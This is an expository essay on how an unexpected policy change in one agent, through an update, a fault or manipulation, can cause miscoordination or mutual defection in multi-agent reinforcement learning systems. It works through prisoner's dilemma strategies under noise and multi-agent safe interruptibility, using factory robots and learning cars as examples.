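# How a policy change in one agent can lead to mutual defection or team failure

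## Agents, policies and the two kinds of game

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, such as robots, vehicles or trading programs, that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Many of these systems work only because each member can rely on the others to keep behaving as they have. For example, two delivery robots can pass each other in a narrow aisle because each keeps to its right. Two firms leave a shared loading bay clear because each has found that the other does the same.

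In *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at LMU Munich, Phan (2023) warned that agents may unexpectedly change their behaviour because of updates, manipulation or flaws, and that even a system whose members all share one goal needs protection against catastrophic failure when this happens. Agents with separate interests face another danger, mutual defection, in which each looks after itself and all end up worse off. Distinguishing these failures requires some terms from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error.

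### Robots on a factory floor

For example, mobile robots might carry parts between machines on a factory floor. Each robot has its own controller, the *agent*, which receives information about the floor and picks the robot's next action. When each agent controls one robot, "agent" and "robot" can be used interchangeably.

At each time step, an agent gets an observation (its position, its load, perhaps the robots nearby) and picks an action, such as driving forward, lifting a part or waiting. It rarely sees the whole floor, so it may also have to use earlier observations. Its *policy* is the rule that maps these observations to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. "If another robot is coming down the aisle, keep right" is part of a policy. A robot's policy has changed if it would now act differently in the same situation. A robot that swerves left to avoid a fallen crate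 has not necessarily changed its policy, because going round crates may always have been part of it.

The *joint policy* is the set of all the agents' policies, written π = (π₁, …, πₙ) for n agents. What happens on the floor depends on what all the robots do at once, so each robot's results depend on the other robots' policies as well as its own. For example, a robot with a good policy can still get stuck behind one that has parked badly.

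After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that the designers attach to what just happened: say +1 for a delivered part and something negative for a collision. The agent's goal is a high *return*, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery ten steps from now counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. Both the floor and the policies may involve chance, so comparisons use the expected return, written Uᵢ(π) for agent i under the joint policy π.

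### One reward or many

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a warehouse with a hundred robots and two ways of rewarding them. Each robot could receive a reward for every order it completes itself, or all hundred could receive the same reward whenever any of them completes an order. These two reward schemes create different games, even though the robots and aisles are the same.

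If the robots all share one reward, they are playing a *cooperative game*, in which whatever helps one helps all of them equally. If each robot has its own reward, they are playing a *general-sum game*, in which their interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, no robot gains from a pile-up in the main aisle, but each gains by grabbing the easy orders first. The textbook uses "general-sum" more broadly, with no restriction on how the rewards relate, so it counts cooperative games as a special case. Here, as in Phan's usage, the term means only the mixed case. Pure competition, as in chess, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, matters much less for this subject.

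*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes everything hard about multi-agent learning to two substitutions, one of which replaces the single reward with one reward per agent. In a cooperative game, a good joint policy is one with the highest expected return. When the agents' returns differ, a joint policy that suits one robot may be terrible for its neighbour, and there is no longer a single number to maximise.

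Game theorists usually fall back on a notion of stability. A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the highest expected return against given policies of the others. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no agent can do better by changing alone. In symbols, with π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i:

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′

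To test whether a joint policy is an equilibrium, we take each agent in turn, hold the other agents' policies fixed, and look for the best policy it could adopt. If any agent can gain by switching, the joint policy is not an equilibrium.

Two robots meet head-on in an aisle. They share a reward of 10 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each robot tosses a coin to pick a side. Neither can improve on that alone, yet they collide half the time and earn 5 on average. A team's best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but a team can also be stuck in a worse one, so Phan is wrong to treat Nash equilibrium and the best joint policy as the same thing in cooperative games.

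In equilibrium, an agent gains nothing by changing its policy alone, but the definition puts no limit on the damage if the agent changes anyway, for example because of a software update. Two robots that both keep left are in equilibrium, and if one of them starts keeping right, their reward drops from 10 to 0.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose the two robots belong to different firms that share the floor. Each robot can carry its empty pallets to the store (cooperate) or dump them in the common aisle (defect). Dumping saves its owner a trip but delays the other firm. The rewards are invented, but they follow the pattern of the *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard example of this kind of game. Each cell lists robot A's reward first.

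| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the robots meet only once. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, even though both firms would prefer mutual cooperation, which would give each robot 3.

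A game like this is a *social dilemma*, in which choices that are rational for each agent leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives exact conditions for games with two players. Mutual cooperation must bring each player a higher payoff than mutual defection (here 3 against 1), being exploited (3 against 0), or taking turns exploiting each other (3 against an average of 2.5, from alternating 5 and 0). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed, if exploiting a cooperator brings a higher payoff than cooperating with it (5 against 3), or fear, if defecting against a defector brings a higher payoff than being exploited by it (1 against 0).

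The prisoner's dilemma contains both motives, while the stag hunt, another of the standard games, contains only fear. In the version Leibo and colleagues give, two hunters get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because neither hunter gains by defecting on a reliable partner, but a hunter who begins to doubt the other has a reason to defect.

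Firms that share a floor meet repeatedly, so a robot's policy can depend on what the other robot did before. Suppose that each robot cooperates until the other defects, and then always defects. A robot that keeps cooperating receives 3 in every round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). A robot that defects now receives 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, cooperating returns 30 and defecting returns 14. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.5. Below that, later rounds are discounted so heavily that the immediate gain of 2 points outweighs the later losses. One can also read γ as the probability that there will be another round, so cooperation can give the higher return if the two robots are likely enough to meet again.

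Neither robot knows which round will be the last. If both knew, they would play the last round as they would a single-round game, and both would defect. Nothing they did in the second-to-last round could then change the outcome of the last, so they would both defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

Repeating the game with no known end makes cooperation possible for self-interested agents but does not guarantee it. A robot whose partner always defects can do no better than defect too, so permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A family of results called the folk theorems shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable among agents that care enough about the future. Agents keep cooperating because of how each expects the other to behave in later rounds, and a change in one agent's policy can upset the other's expectations.

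### Why learned policies fit their partners

Engineers often don't know which joint policy would be best for a floor full of robots, so they let the agents find one by *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL). All the agents begin with random policies. At each step they act, the environment moves to a new state, and every agent receives its reward. Over many runs, or episodes, a learning algorithm shifts each policy towards the actions that have brought higher returns. In the simplest variant, independent learning, each agent learns as though it were alone and the other robots were just part of the scenery. With two robots, the floor as robot 1 experiences it behaves like this:

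P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over all actions a₂ of robot 2

The chance that the floor passes from state s to state s′ when robot 1 takes action a₁ is an average over everything robot 2 might do, weighted by robot 2's policy, π₂. If π₂ changes, robot 1 is in effect working on a different floor, even though the machines haven't moved. During training, learning may never settle because each agent is adapting to partners who are adapting to it, but the agents can still respond to each other's changes. If training then stops, robot 1 keeps a policy fitted to the partner it had at the time.

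A small experiment by Albrecht and colleagues illustrates how close that fit can be. Two robots on an 11-by-11 grid had to collect a light item, which either could lift, and a heavy one, which required both. The researchers trained the pair with independent learning and with a single central learner that chose both robots' actions. Both methods produced the same optimal 13-step routine, in which one robot drives straight to the heavy item and waits while the other fetches the light item and then joins it.

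Waiting there is right only because the partner comes. If the partner broke down on the way while the first robot was waiting, the state would stop changing, and a fixed policy that depends only on the present state would keep the first robot waiting until the episode ended at step 50. The pair would lose the reward for the heavy item, which is two thirds of the total in this task.

A team can fail even when every agent in it works properly. For example, two factories might train their robot fleets separately, so that one fleet learns to keep left and the other to keep right. Both fleets run smoothly, but a robot moved from the first factory to the second will block the aisle, although it drives as well as before. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real system loses this way, but Phan points out that researchers often evaluate a system with exactly the same agents it had in training,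 and such tests can't measure this loss.

### Where defection is possible

Strictly, only the firm that dumps its pallets has defected, although in everyday speech the misplaced robot has also "stopped cooperating". Leibo and colleagues treat defection as a property of whole policies rather than single actions, and often as a matter of degree. In one of their games, where two players gather apples and can knock each other out for a while with a beam, they classify a policy by how often it uses the beam. By the same standard, a robot has defected if it leaves a pallet in the aisle whenever that saves a trip, but not if it does so only once.

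Greed, the temptation to exploit a cooperating partner, cannot arise when the robots share a single reward. If one robot defects and the other cooperates, both receive the same reward. By the conditions above, mutual cooperation brings a higher reward than being exploited, so it also brings a higher reward than exploiting. Something like fear can remain, for instance when a faster loading routine works only if both robots switch to it and a robot that switches alone delays them both. But the robots' interests still don't conflict, since both gain if they both switch.

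A team fails through *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal take actions that do not fit together. Examples are the robot that keeps right among robots that keep left, and the robot that waits at the heavy item for a partner that has broken down. Manipulation is harder to classify. If an attacker reprograms one robot to block the aisle, that robot is in effect pursuing a different reward, and the fleet is no longer playing a cooperative game in the strict sense. The other robots still pursue the old reward, using policies they learned when the whole fleet shared it.

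## Partial change: when one agent stops behaving as the others expect

A *partial change* is an unexpected change in the behaviour of some agents in a system, usually just one, while the others keep their policies. Phan borrows the idea from distributed computing, where engineers plan for the failure of individual machines in a network, and says such changes can come from updates, manipulation, and flaws in hardware or software.

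*Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) gives an everyday example of an update, in which agents drop out for maintenance while other versions stand in for them, so the rest of the team has to work with newcomers. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a case of manipulation involving two self-driving cars that learn as they drive. A malicious passenger in the front car keeps taking over to brake, to teach the car behind a dangerous habit.

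*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) tests a main agent that has to gather evidence from its colleagues. To isolate a single flaw, the researchers change how exactly one colleague replies but keep the task and its correct answer the same. In one task, the colleague should report on a clearance for March but instead reports a failed clearance for April. If the main agent doesn't notice the wrong month, it concludes that no candidate is eligible, although the correct answer is Marcus.

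A partial change begins when one agent acts differently while another still relies on its earlier behaviour. A new instruction or version number alone is not enough. In a scenario from *When the Plan Changes* (2026), two agents are making a repair when an authorised update makes delivering bottled water the priority. Agent A confirms that it has understood the update but keeps repairing. Agent B has lost its connection and also keeps repairing. Neither has changed its behaviour yet, so B still has the help it was relying on. The partial change would begin if A left to fetch the water while B still counted on that help.

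### Other kinds of change

Phan divides disturbances into external ones, which happen whatever the agents do, such as earthquakes, and internal ones, which the agents' own behaviour causes. Partial changes are internal. But the dissertation lists defection as an internal disturbance and later classes agents that defect from a cooperation protocol as external. An earthquake that bends one robot's arm also fits both categories. It is more useful to classify a disturbance by what the other robots are now wrong about. When a machine has moved, they are wrong about the layout of the floor, whereas when one robot has changed, they are wrong only about that robot.

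Rewards can also change while every agent behaves as before. If the factory starts paying double for urgent parts, the robots' old policies may no longer be the best ones. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such shifts, in the objective or the environment, while a speaker and a listener are still learning to cooperate. The risk is that the agents keep relying on experience from before the shift.

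Policies also change during ordinary learning, but then the partners adapt too, which they don't in a partial change. The distinction isn't sharp, because an agent that keeps learning after deployment while its partners have stopped could change as much in a month as an update would change it overnight.

Finally, a partial change need not benefit the agent that changes, unlike the deviations that rule out a Nash equilibrium. A robot with a seized wheel gains nothing by stopping. Some unexpected changes are profitable, such as when a firm secretly reprograms its robot to dump pallets in a one-off encounter. But if the robots are likely enough to meet again, permanent defection also hurts the defecting robot's owner, so a bad update is a more likely explanation than greed.

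### The argument behind Phan's claim

Phan counts both mutual defection and degraded performance in a team as catastrophic failures that a partial change can cause. The dissertation doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need these:

1. Agents that cooperate have policies that depend on their partners' behaviour.
2. Agents in real use change.
3. When one agent changes, the loss can exceed what that agent contributed.
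4. So one change can cause the whole system to fail.

According to *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025), most successful MARL methods assume that agents reliably carry out their actions, and performance can degrade severely when a fault breaks this assumption. But engineers can train agents to adapt when a teammate drops out. In *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026), five bodies carry a round table 1.4 metres across. After 6.7 seconds, one lets go and walks away. The other four space themselves out again, keep carrying the table, and put it down at about 17 seconds. A single policy controls all five bodies and receives the current team membership at every control step.

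This is a good counterexample, but the other four carriers don't have to work out that the fifth has left, because it also disappears from the team information they receive. A carrier that stopped lifting but still appeared in that information would be a much harder test.

Agents change as developers update software and motors wear out, but these changes may not have to be unexpected. An operator can stop the fleet, update every robot, and test the new versions together before restarting. Phan gives no figures for how often unexpected changes occur despite such precautions. However, the precautions only work for planned updates, and attacks and motor failures can happen at any time.

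A fair measure of an agent's contribution is how much less the team would have earned if it had planned without that agent from the start. The loss an agent causes can exceed this amount. Phan and colleagues simulate a factory in which agents move between machines along narrow paths. In the version with four agents, one hostile agent can park on the entry path and shut the others out. The team then loses the work of everyone stuck outside, which is more than the single share of work it would have lost by planning without the hostile agent.

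Often, though, the loss should be smaller than the agent's share because the others can take over its work, as the four remaining carriers did. Phan and colleagues expected larger teams to cope better for this reason. They found the opposite for methods trained only to cooperate, whose worst-case performance was especially poor with 16 agents compared with four. But even their mildest failure test replaced a quarter of the team, or four agents out of 16, so we can't tell from this result whether a single changed agent does more damage in a larger team.

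The conclusion is only that one change *can* cause system-wide failure, and a single blocked entrance is enough to prove it. It would be much more interesting to know how often this happens and how bad it usually is. Phan uses "catastrophic failure" for any degraded performance in a team, however mild, so the term doesn't indicate severity.

All the dissertation's tests of methods against partial change use cooperative games. In its closest general-sum experiment, 12 agents harvest apples and reward one another through a protocol of acknowledgements. Agents that defected from the protocol did not reduce the group's total reward. Breaking the protocol is different from grabbing all the apples, so this result doesn't refute the claim that partial change can lead to mutual defection, but the dissertation never demonstrates that claim either.

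### Direct loss and response effect

When one agent changes, some of the damage comes from what that agent now does, and some may come from how the others react. It helps to keep separate accounts of the two. Let J be the joint reward per round: the sum of the rewards if agents have separate ones, or the shared reward, counted once, in a team. J₀ is its value before the change, J₁ its value when one agent has changed and the others still act as before, and J₂ its value once the others have reacted. Then

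J₂ − J₀ = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁)

or, in words, total change = direct loss + response effect. A loss enters as a negative number.

Suppose the two robots with the pallets both play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's previous move. At some point, robot A starts defecting in every round.

| | A's reward | B's reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3 | 3 | 6 |
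| First round of defection | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Every later round | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The direct loss is −1 and the response effect is −3, so the total change is −4 per round. Three quarters of the loss comes from B's reaction, although nothing is wrong with B. B's policy hasn't changed, and defecting against a defector gets it 1 per round instead of 0. Since B's policy already included this reaction, "act as before" has to refer to the others' actions rather than their policies. If B learned a new policy, the result would also count towards the response effect.

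Reactions can also help. In the aisle, one robot's switch to the right lost the pair all 10 points, but if the other robot notices and switches too, the pair regains them. The direct effect is −10, the response effect is +10, and the total change is zero.

The equation holds for any value of J₁, because J₁ cancels out, so the equation alone cannot confirm Phan's claim. Experiments have to establish how large the two terms are. That can be difficult when partners react within a fraction of a second, because researchers then cannot observe J₁ and have to simulate what would have happened if the partners had not reacted.

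The split also doesn't show how much each agent is to blame. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if only one party's agents change their policies, those changes alone determine how the results change. In the pallet example, B's policy stays fixed, so A's switch accounts for all 4 lost points, including the 3 that pass through B.

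In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) split the effect of a single action in a related way. One part, which builds on a concept from *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), passes through the agents' later actions, and the other passes through the state of the environment. In one of their simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. About 46% of this effect comes from how the two would have acted afterwards, and about 54% from the change in the patient's condition.

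Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that two such parts may not add up to the total if both are measured from the original course of events. In the aisle example, if both robots start by keeping left, a switch by either one alone causes a loss of 10. These two losses add up to 20, but the robots lose nothing if both switch. The equation above avoids this problem by measuring the reaction only after the first robot has changed.

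### Hard cases

A robot's camera slips in its mount, so the robot estimates its position as further left than it is. It still runs the same "keep right" software but now drives somewhere else. In Phan's formal model, a separate function Ω maps the state s of the world to the observations that the policy π uses. The fault changes the probability of action a from π(a | Ω(s)) to π(a | Ω′(s)) but leaves π the same. Strictly, no policy has changed, even though Phan lists hardware flaws among the reasons agents alter their policies. But the other robots encounter only the resulting behaviour, so it makes sense to count this as a partial change. The distinction matters mostly for repairs, because reinstalling the software would not fix the camera's position.

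An update to weights (the learned numbers in a neural network) that all agents share is a partial change only if it reaches some agents before others. A fleet that switches overnight from keeping left to keeping right has no problem in the morning, but if the rollout takes a week, the change is partial for that week. Even a simultaneous update can cause miscoordination. *When Cooperation Must Change* (2026), which deals with making agents forget a learned convention, warns that they may drop the old one without agreeing on another, so its method includes a stage that trains them on replacement joint actions. The split into direct loss and response effect doesn't apply to such a failure, because there are no unchanged partners whose behavior can be held fixed.

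A partial change can also happen when agents share weights. The carrier that walked away from the table ran the same policy as the other four but had a different goal.

An update that makes one agent better at its own job can still be a partial change, since the definition doesn't require the agent to get worse. Suppose four robots deliver 10 parts an hour each, and an update lets one of them deliver 12 by using the main aisle. The aisle is wide enough for everyone, but the other three slow down whenever a robot comes near, and each now delivers 9. The joint total would rise from 40 to 42 if the others kept their speed, but it falls to 39 because they slow down. The "direct loss" is a gain of 2, which the response effect of −3 outweighs. *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026), a position paper on remote robot teams, makes the general point that agents adapting independently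 may each find a promising update and still not improve the team.

The hardest case is the pair of learning cars, this time without malice. Both cars earn a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the car in front. Adam rides in front and Bob behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because the small penalty reduces its reward less than Adam's braking did. When it snows, Adam needs to brake but can't do so safely.

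Adam's interventions count as a partial change for the same reason the slipped camera does, because the car behind has to deal with what the front car does, whoever is controlling it. Phan also mentions human intervention as a possible disturbance without hostile intent. But the reward makes the result look far too good, because it doesn't measure the loss of Adam's ability to brake in an emergency. The direct loss is the delay from braking, and the response effect is positive because the cars speed up again once Bob's car tailgates.

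Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong earlier defined a single agent as *safely interruptible* if it learns a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. Applying this definition to each car separately doesn't help, because nobody interrupts Bob's car, but it learns from what happens to Adam's. Optimality is also a poor standard here, because the best policy for one car depends on the other. *Dynamic safe interruptibility* instead requires the agents to keep trying every action in every state, however often people interrupt them. It also requires that, given an agent's current value estimates, the state and the action it records, its next update must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

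In an invented example, two agents earn 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise, and the partner picks left 90% of the time. An independent learner, which records only its own actions, learns values of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. If an operator then forces the partner to go right in half of the rounds, left is worth only 0.45 and right 0.55, so the learner switches to right. A joint-action learner, which records both agents' actions, avoids this problem because left with left is still worth 1 and left with right is still worth 0. The operator changes only how often each pair occurs.

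*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves both results for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of such values, provided the agents explore enough. It also shows that the requirement holds again for independent learners if every agent receives a signal whenever any agent has been interrupted and leaves those steps out of its learning. In the example, the value of left goes back to 0.9. The proofs don't cover neural networks, and interruptions can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

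The repair has a drawback for anyone worried about partial change. Bob's car no longer learns to tailgate, but it also learns nothing else from Adam's braking, including how to follow safely behind a car that may brake at any moment.

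## Mutual defection between two agents

The prospect of later rounds can keep the two robots with the pallets cooperating, as long as neither knows which round will be the last. Axelrod (2000) calls this prospect the "shadow of the future".

Reciprocity deters A from dumping pallets because B's next move depends on A's last one. But B reacts the same way when a jammed gripper makes A drop a pallet, and A then reacts to B's reaction. So reciprocity, which sustains cooperation, can also spread the effects of a fault from one robot to the other.

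### How one mistake spreads

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*). In those tournaments, though, every move was carried out as intended.

Suppose both robots play tit-for-tat with the same rewards as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting the other robot, and 0 for being exploited. In round 2, A's gripper jams and A leaves a pallet in the aisle.

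| Round | A's move | B's move | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, and from then on they swap roles every round. Each now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. The gripper jammed only once, and both robots have followed their policies exactly since then. The direct loss is one point of joint reward in round 2, and the response effect is the loss of another point in every later round.

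The alternation lasts until either robot makes another mistake. In each round, one robot is due to defect and the other to cooperate. If the robot due to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and mutual cooperation resumes. If the robot due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect, and they keep copying each other's defections until another mistake returns them to alternation.

We can work out how much time the robots spend in each condition. Suppose each robot does the opposite of what it intends with a small probability ε per round. Let c, a and d be the long-run shares of rounds with mutual cooperation, alternation and mutual defection. Either robot's mistake ends mutual cooperation, but only one robot's mistake turns alternation back into cooperation. In the long run, the robots must enter and leave mutual cooperation equally often, and the same goes for mutual defection:

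2εc = εa and 2εd = εa

Since the three shares add up to 1, c = 1/4, a = 1/2 and d = 1/4. The average reward per robot is therefore

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

The error rate ε cancels out, so robots that make one mistake in a million moves end up with the same long-run average as robots that make one in a thousand, but they take longer to reach it. At one mistake per thousand moves, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds on average.

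*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists how often two players with the same strategy cooperate when errors are rare, for all 16 deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate half the time, which agrees with the calculation above. Some strategies do better and others do much worse, such as *grim trigger*, for which the rate is zero.

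Under grim trigger, described in the first section, a robot cooperates until the other defects, and then always defects. After A's gripper jams, B defects from then on, and A does the same as soon as it sees B defect. A earns 5, then 0, then 1 in every later round, while B earns 0, then 5, then 1. The jam permanently cuts the joint reward from 6 to 2 per round.

### When an update removes the reason to cooperate

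Grim trigger has one advantage, which is that it deters even fairly impatient partners. The returns from the first section make cooperating with a grim-trigger partner at least as good as defecting if

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what the robot gains by defecting now, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff from exploiting its partner and its payoff from mutual defection.

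Now suppose both robots play grim trigger with a discount factor of 0.6, and an update lowers A's factor to 0.4, perhaps because A's owner wants faster deliveries.

| A's discount factor | A's return if it cooperates | A's return if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.67 |

The new discount factor doesn't change A's behaviour by itself, because a robot following a fixed policy doesn't use its discount factor. But once A plans or trains again with the new factor, it will defect because defection now gives it a higher return. B then defects too, and B's return, calculated with its own factor of 0.6, falls from 7.5 to 1.5.

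Nothing has malfunctioned here, unlike in the jammed gripper case. The update succeeded by A's own measure, since 5.67 is more than 5. But an operator who looks at the average reward per round would see A's drop from 3 to 1. Reversing the update wouldn't help, because B will now defect whatever A does, so A can do no better than defect as well.

If B played tit-for-tat, a single cooperative move by A would make B cooperate again, but tit-for-tat deters defection less than grim trigger does. A can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which returns 5/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.6 this is 7.81, more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation. With these rewards, tit-for-tat sustains steady cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 2/3, so an update that lowers A's discount factor from 0.7 to 0.6 could end steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner but not with a grim-trigger partner.

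### Repairs and their price

A good repair ends the retaliation that follows a mistake without making deliberate defection profitable. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three possible repairs for games in which players sometimes fail to carry out the move they chose.

In *generous tit-for-tat*, the simplest of them, the robot copies its partner's cooperation but still cooperates with some probability q after a defection. If both robots play this way, retaliation lasts only until one of them responds to a defection by cooperating. With q = 1/3, the expected joint loss from a single mistake is 1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … = 3 points, whereas two strict tit-for-tat players lose a point every round until the next mistake.

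How generous can a robot be? Suppose that A deliberately defects once against a generous B and then goes back to cooperating. A gains 2 points in the first round. In the next round, A earns 3 as usual if B lets it pass and 0 if B retaliates, so A loses 3(1 − q) on average. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

3(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1/3

This ignores discounting, which tightens the limit because the punishment comes a round later than the gain. With γ = 0.9, q can be at most about 0.26. The limit reaches zero at γ = 2/3, where strict tit-for-tat also stops sustaining cooperation.

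A partner that always defects earns 5 when B forgives it and cooperates, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q. With q = 1/3, that is 2.33 per round, compared with 1 against strict tit-for-tat. A rational partner still has no reason to defect permanently, because cooperating would earn it 3. But a robot with a broken controller doesn't compare payoffs, and forgiving it lowers B's payoff from 1 to 0.67 per round.

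*Contrite tit-for-tat* avoids this loss. Each robot starts in good standing and loses it by defecting without justification. A robot in bad standing regains good standing by cooperating once. Until it does, its partner may defect against it without losing standing. When A's gripper jams, B retaliates once, A does not retaliate in turn, and both then cooperate. The two robots lose 2 points in total, and a permanent defector gets no more than it would against strict tit-for-tat.

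Contrition works only if A knows that it did something wrong. Suppose that A's gripper works but B's camera shows a pallet that isn't there. B retaliates and believes it is justified. A has seen B defect for no reason, so A retaliates in the next round and also believes it is justified. The two then alternate retaliations, just as strict tit-for-tat players do. Wu and Axelrod's results don't cover a faulty camera, because the noise they studied consists of errors in carrying out a choice.

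*Win-stay, lose-shift*, which many researchers call Pavlov, ignores standing and even who did what. A robot repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. After A defects by mistake, A has earned 5 and defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The pair recovers in two rounds, but B bears the whole loss. Over those rounds, A earns 6 points, the same as it would have earned without the mistake, while B earns 1 point instead of 6.

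Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a permanent defector. B cooperates and earns 0, switches to defection and earns 1, then switches back because 1 also counts as a loss. The defector averages 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating, while B averages 0.5. Kraines and Kraines (1995), in *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, found a similar weakness in a wider family of learning strategies, which reach cooperation with many kinds of partner but let some of them exploit the learner somewhat.

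| Strategy | Joint cost of one mistake if both play it | Long-run average with rare mistakes | Permanent defector's average against it | Average for the defector's partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 4 per round, permanently | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 per round until the next mistake | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 3 in total, on average | about 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
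| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 in total | about 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 in total | about 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best in this table, if the robots can recognise their own mistakes. Wu and Axelrod reached a similar conclusion from tournaments, theory and ecological simulations (in which strategies that do well become more common). Generous tit-for-tat did very well among players that had not adapted to noise. Once the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation. Wu and Axelrod judged that Pavlov was not robust.

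That verdict contradicts *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993), which simulated the evolution of mixed populations of probabilistic strategies, with mutation and selection, and reported that Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) was unexpectedly successful. The results probably differ because Pavlov faced different opponents. It does well with copies of itself and poorly with persistent defectors, so its success depends on how many defectors are left. A designer who worries about a partner breaking down or turning hostile should give more weight to Wu and Axelrod's result, because that partner may become the kind of persistent defector that Pavlov handles worst.

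Later work has narrowed the case for win-stay, lose-shift further. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* notes that only three of the 16 strategies it lists cooperate fully with themselves when errors are rare. Of these, only win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium, and only if the benefit of cooperation to the partner is at least twice its cost to the cooperator. The robots' rewards don't have this simple form, but we can compare them directly. A robot that defects once against a win-stay, lose-shift partner earns 5 and then 1, compared with 3 and 3 for cooperating. The totals are equal, so the robot does better by defecting if it discounts later rewards at all.

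*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) shows that the strategies that sustain cooperation also depend on whether players move at the same time or take turns. With simultaneous moves, win-stay, lose-shift can be stable if errors are rare and cooperation is valuable enough. When players take turns, stable cooperation requires them to randomise, cooperating after mutual defection with a probability that depends on the rewards and the error rate. Real robots rarely move at the same time, so a designer can't assume that a strategy tested in simultaneous rounds will recover equally well in practice.

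Another option is to wait for more evidence before retaliating. A robot that plays tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, so the single jammed gripper lowers the score by only one point. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes this strategy as much more forgiving than tit-for-tat under noise while still resistant to exploitation. For the pallet robots, however, it is too generous, because a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points per round.

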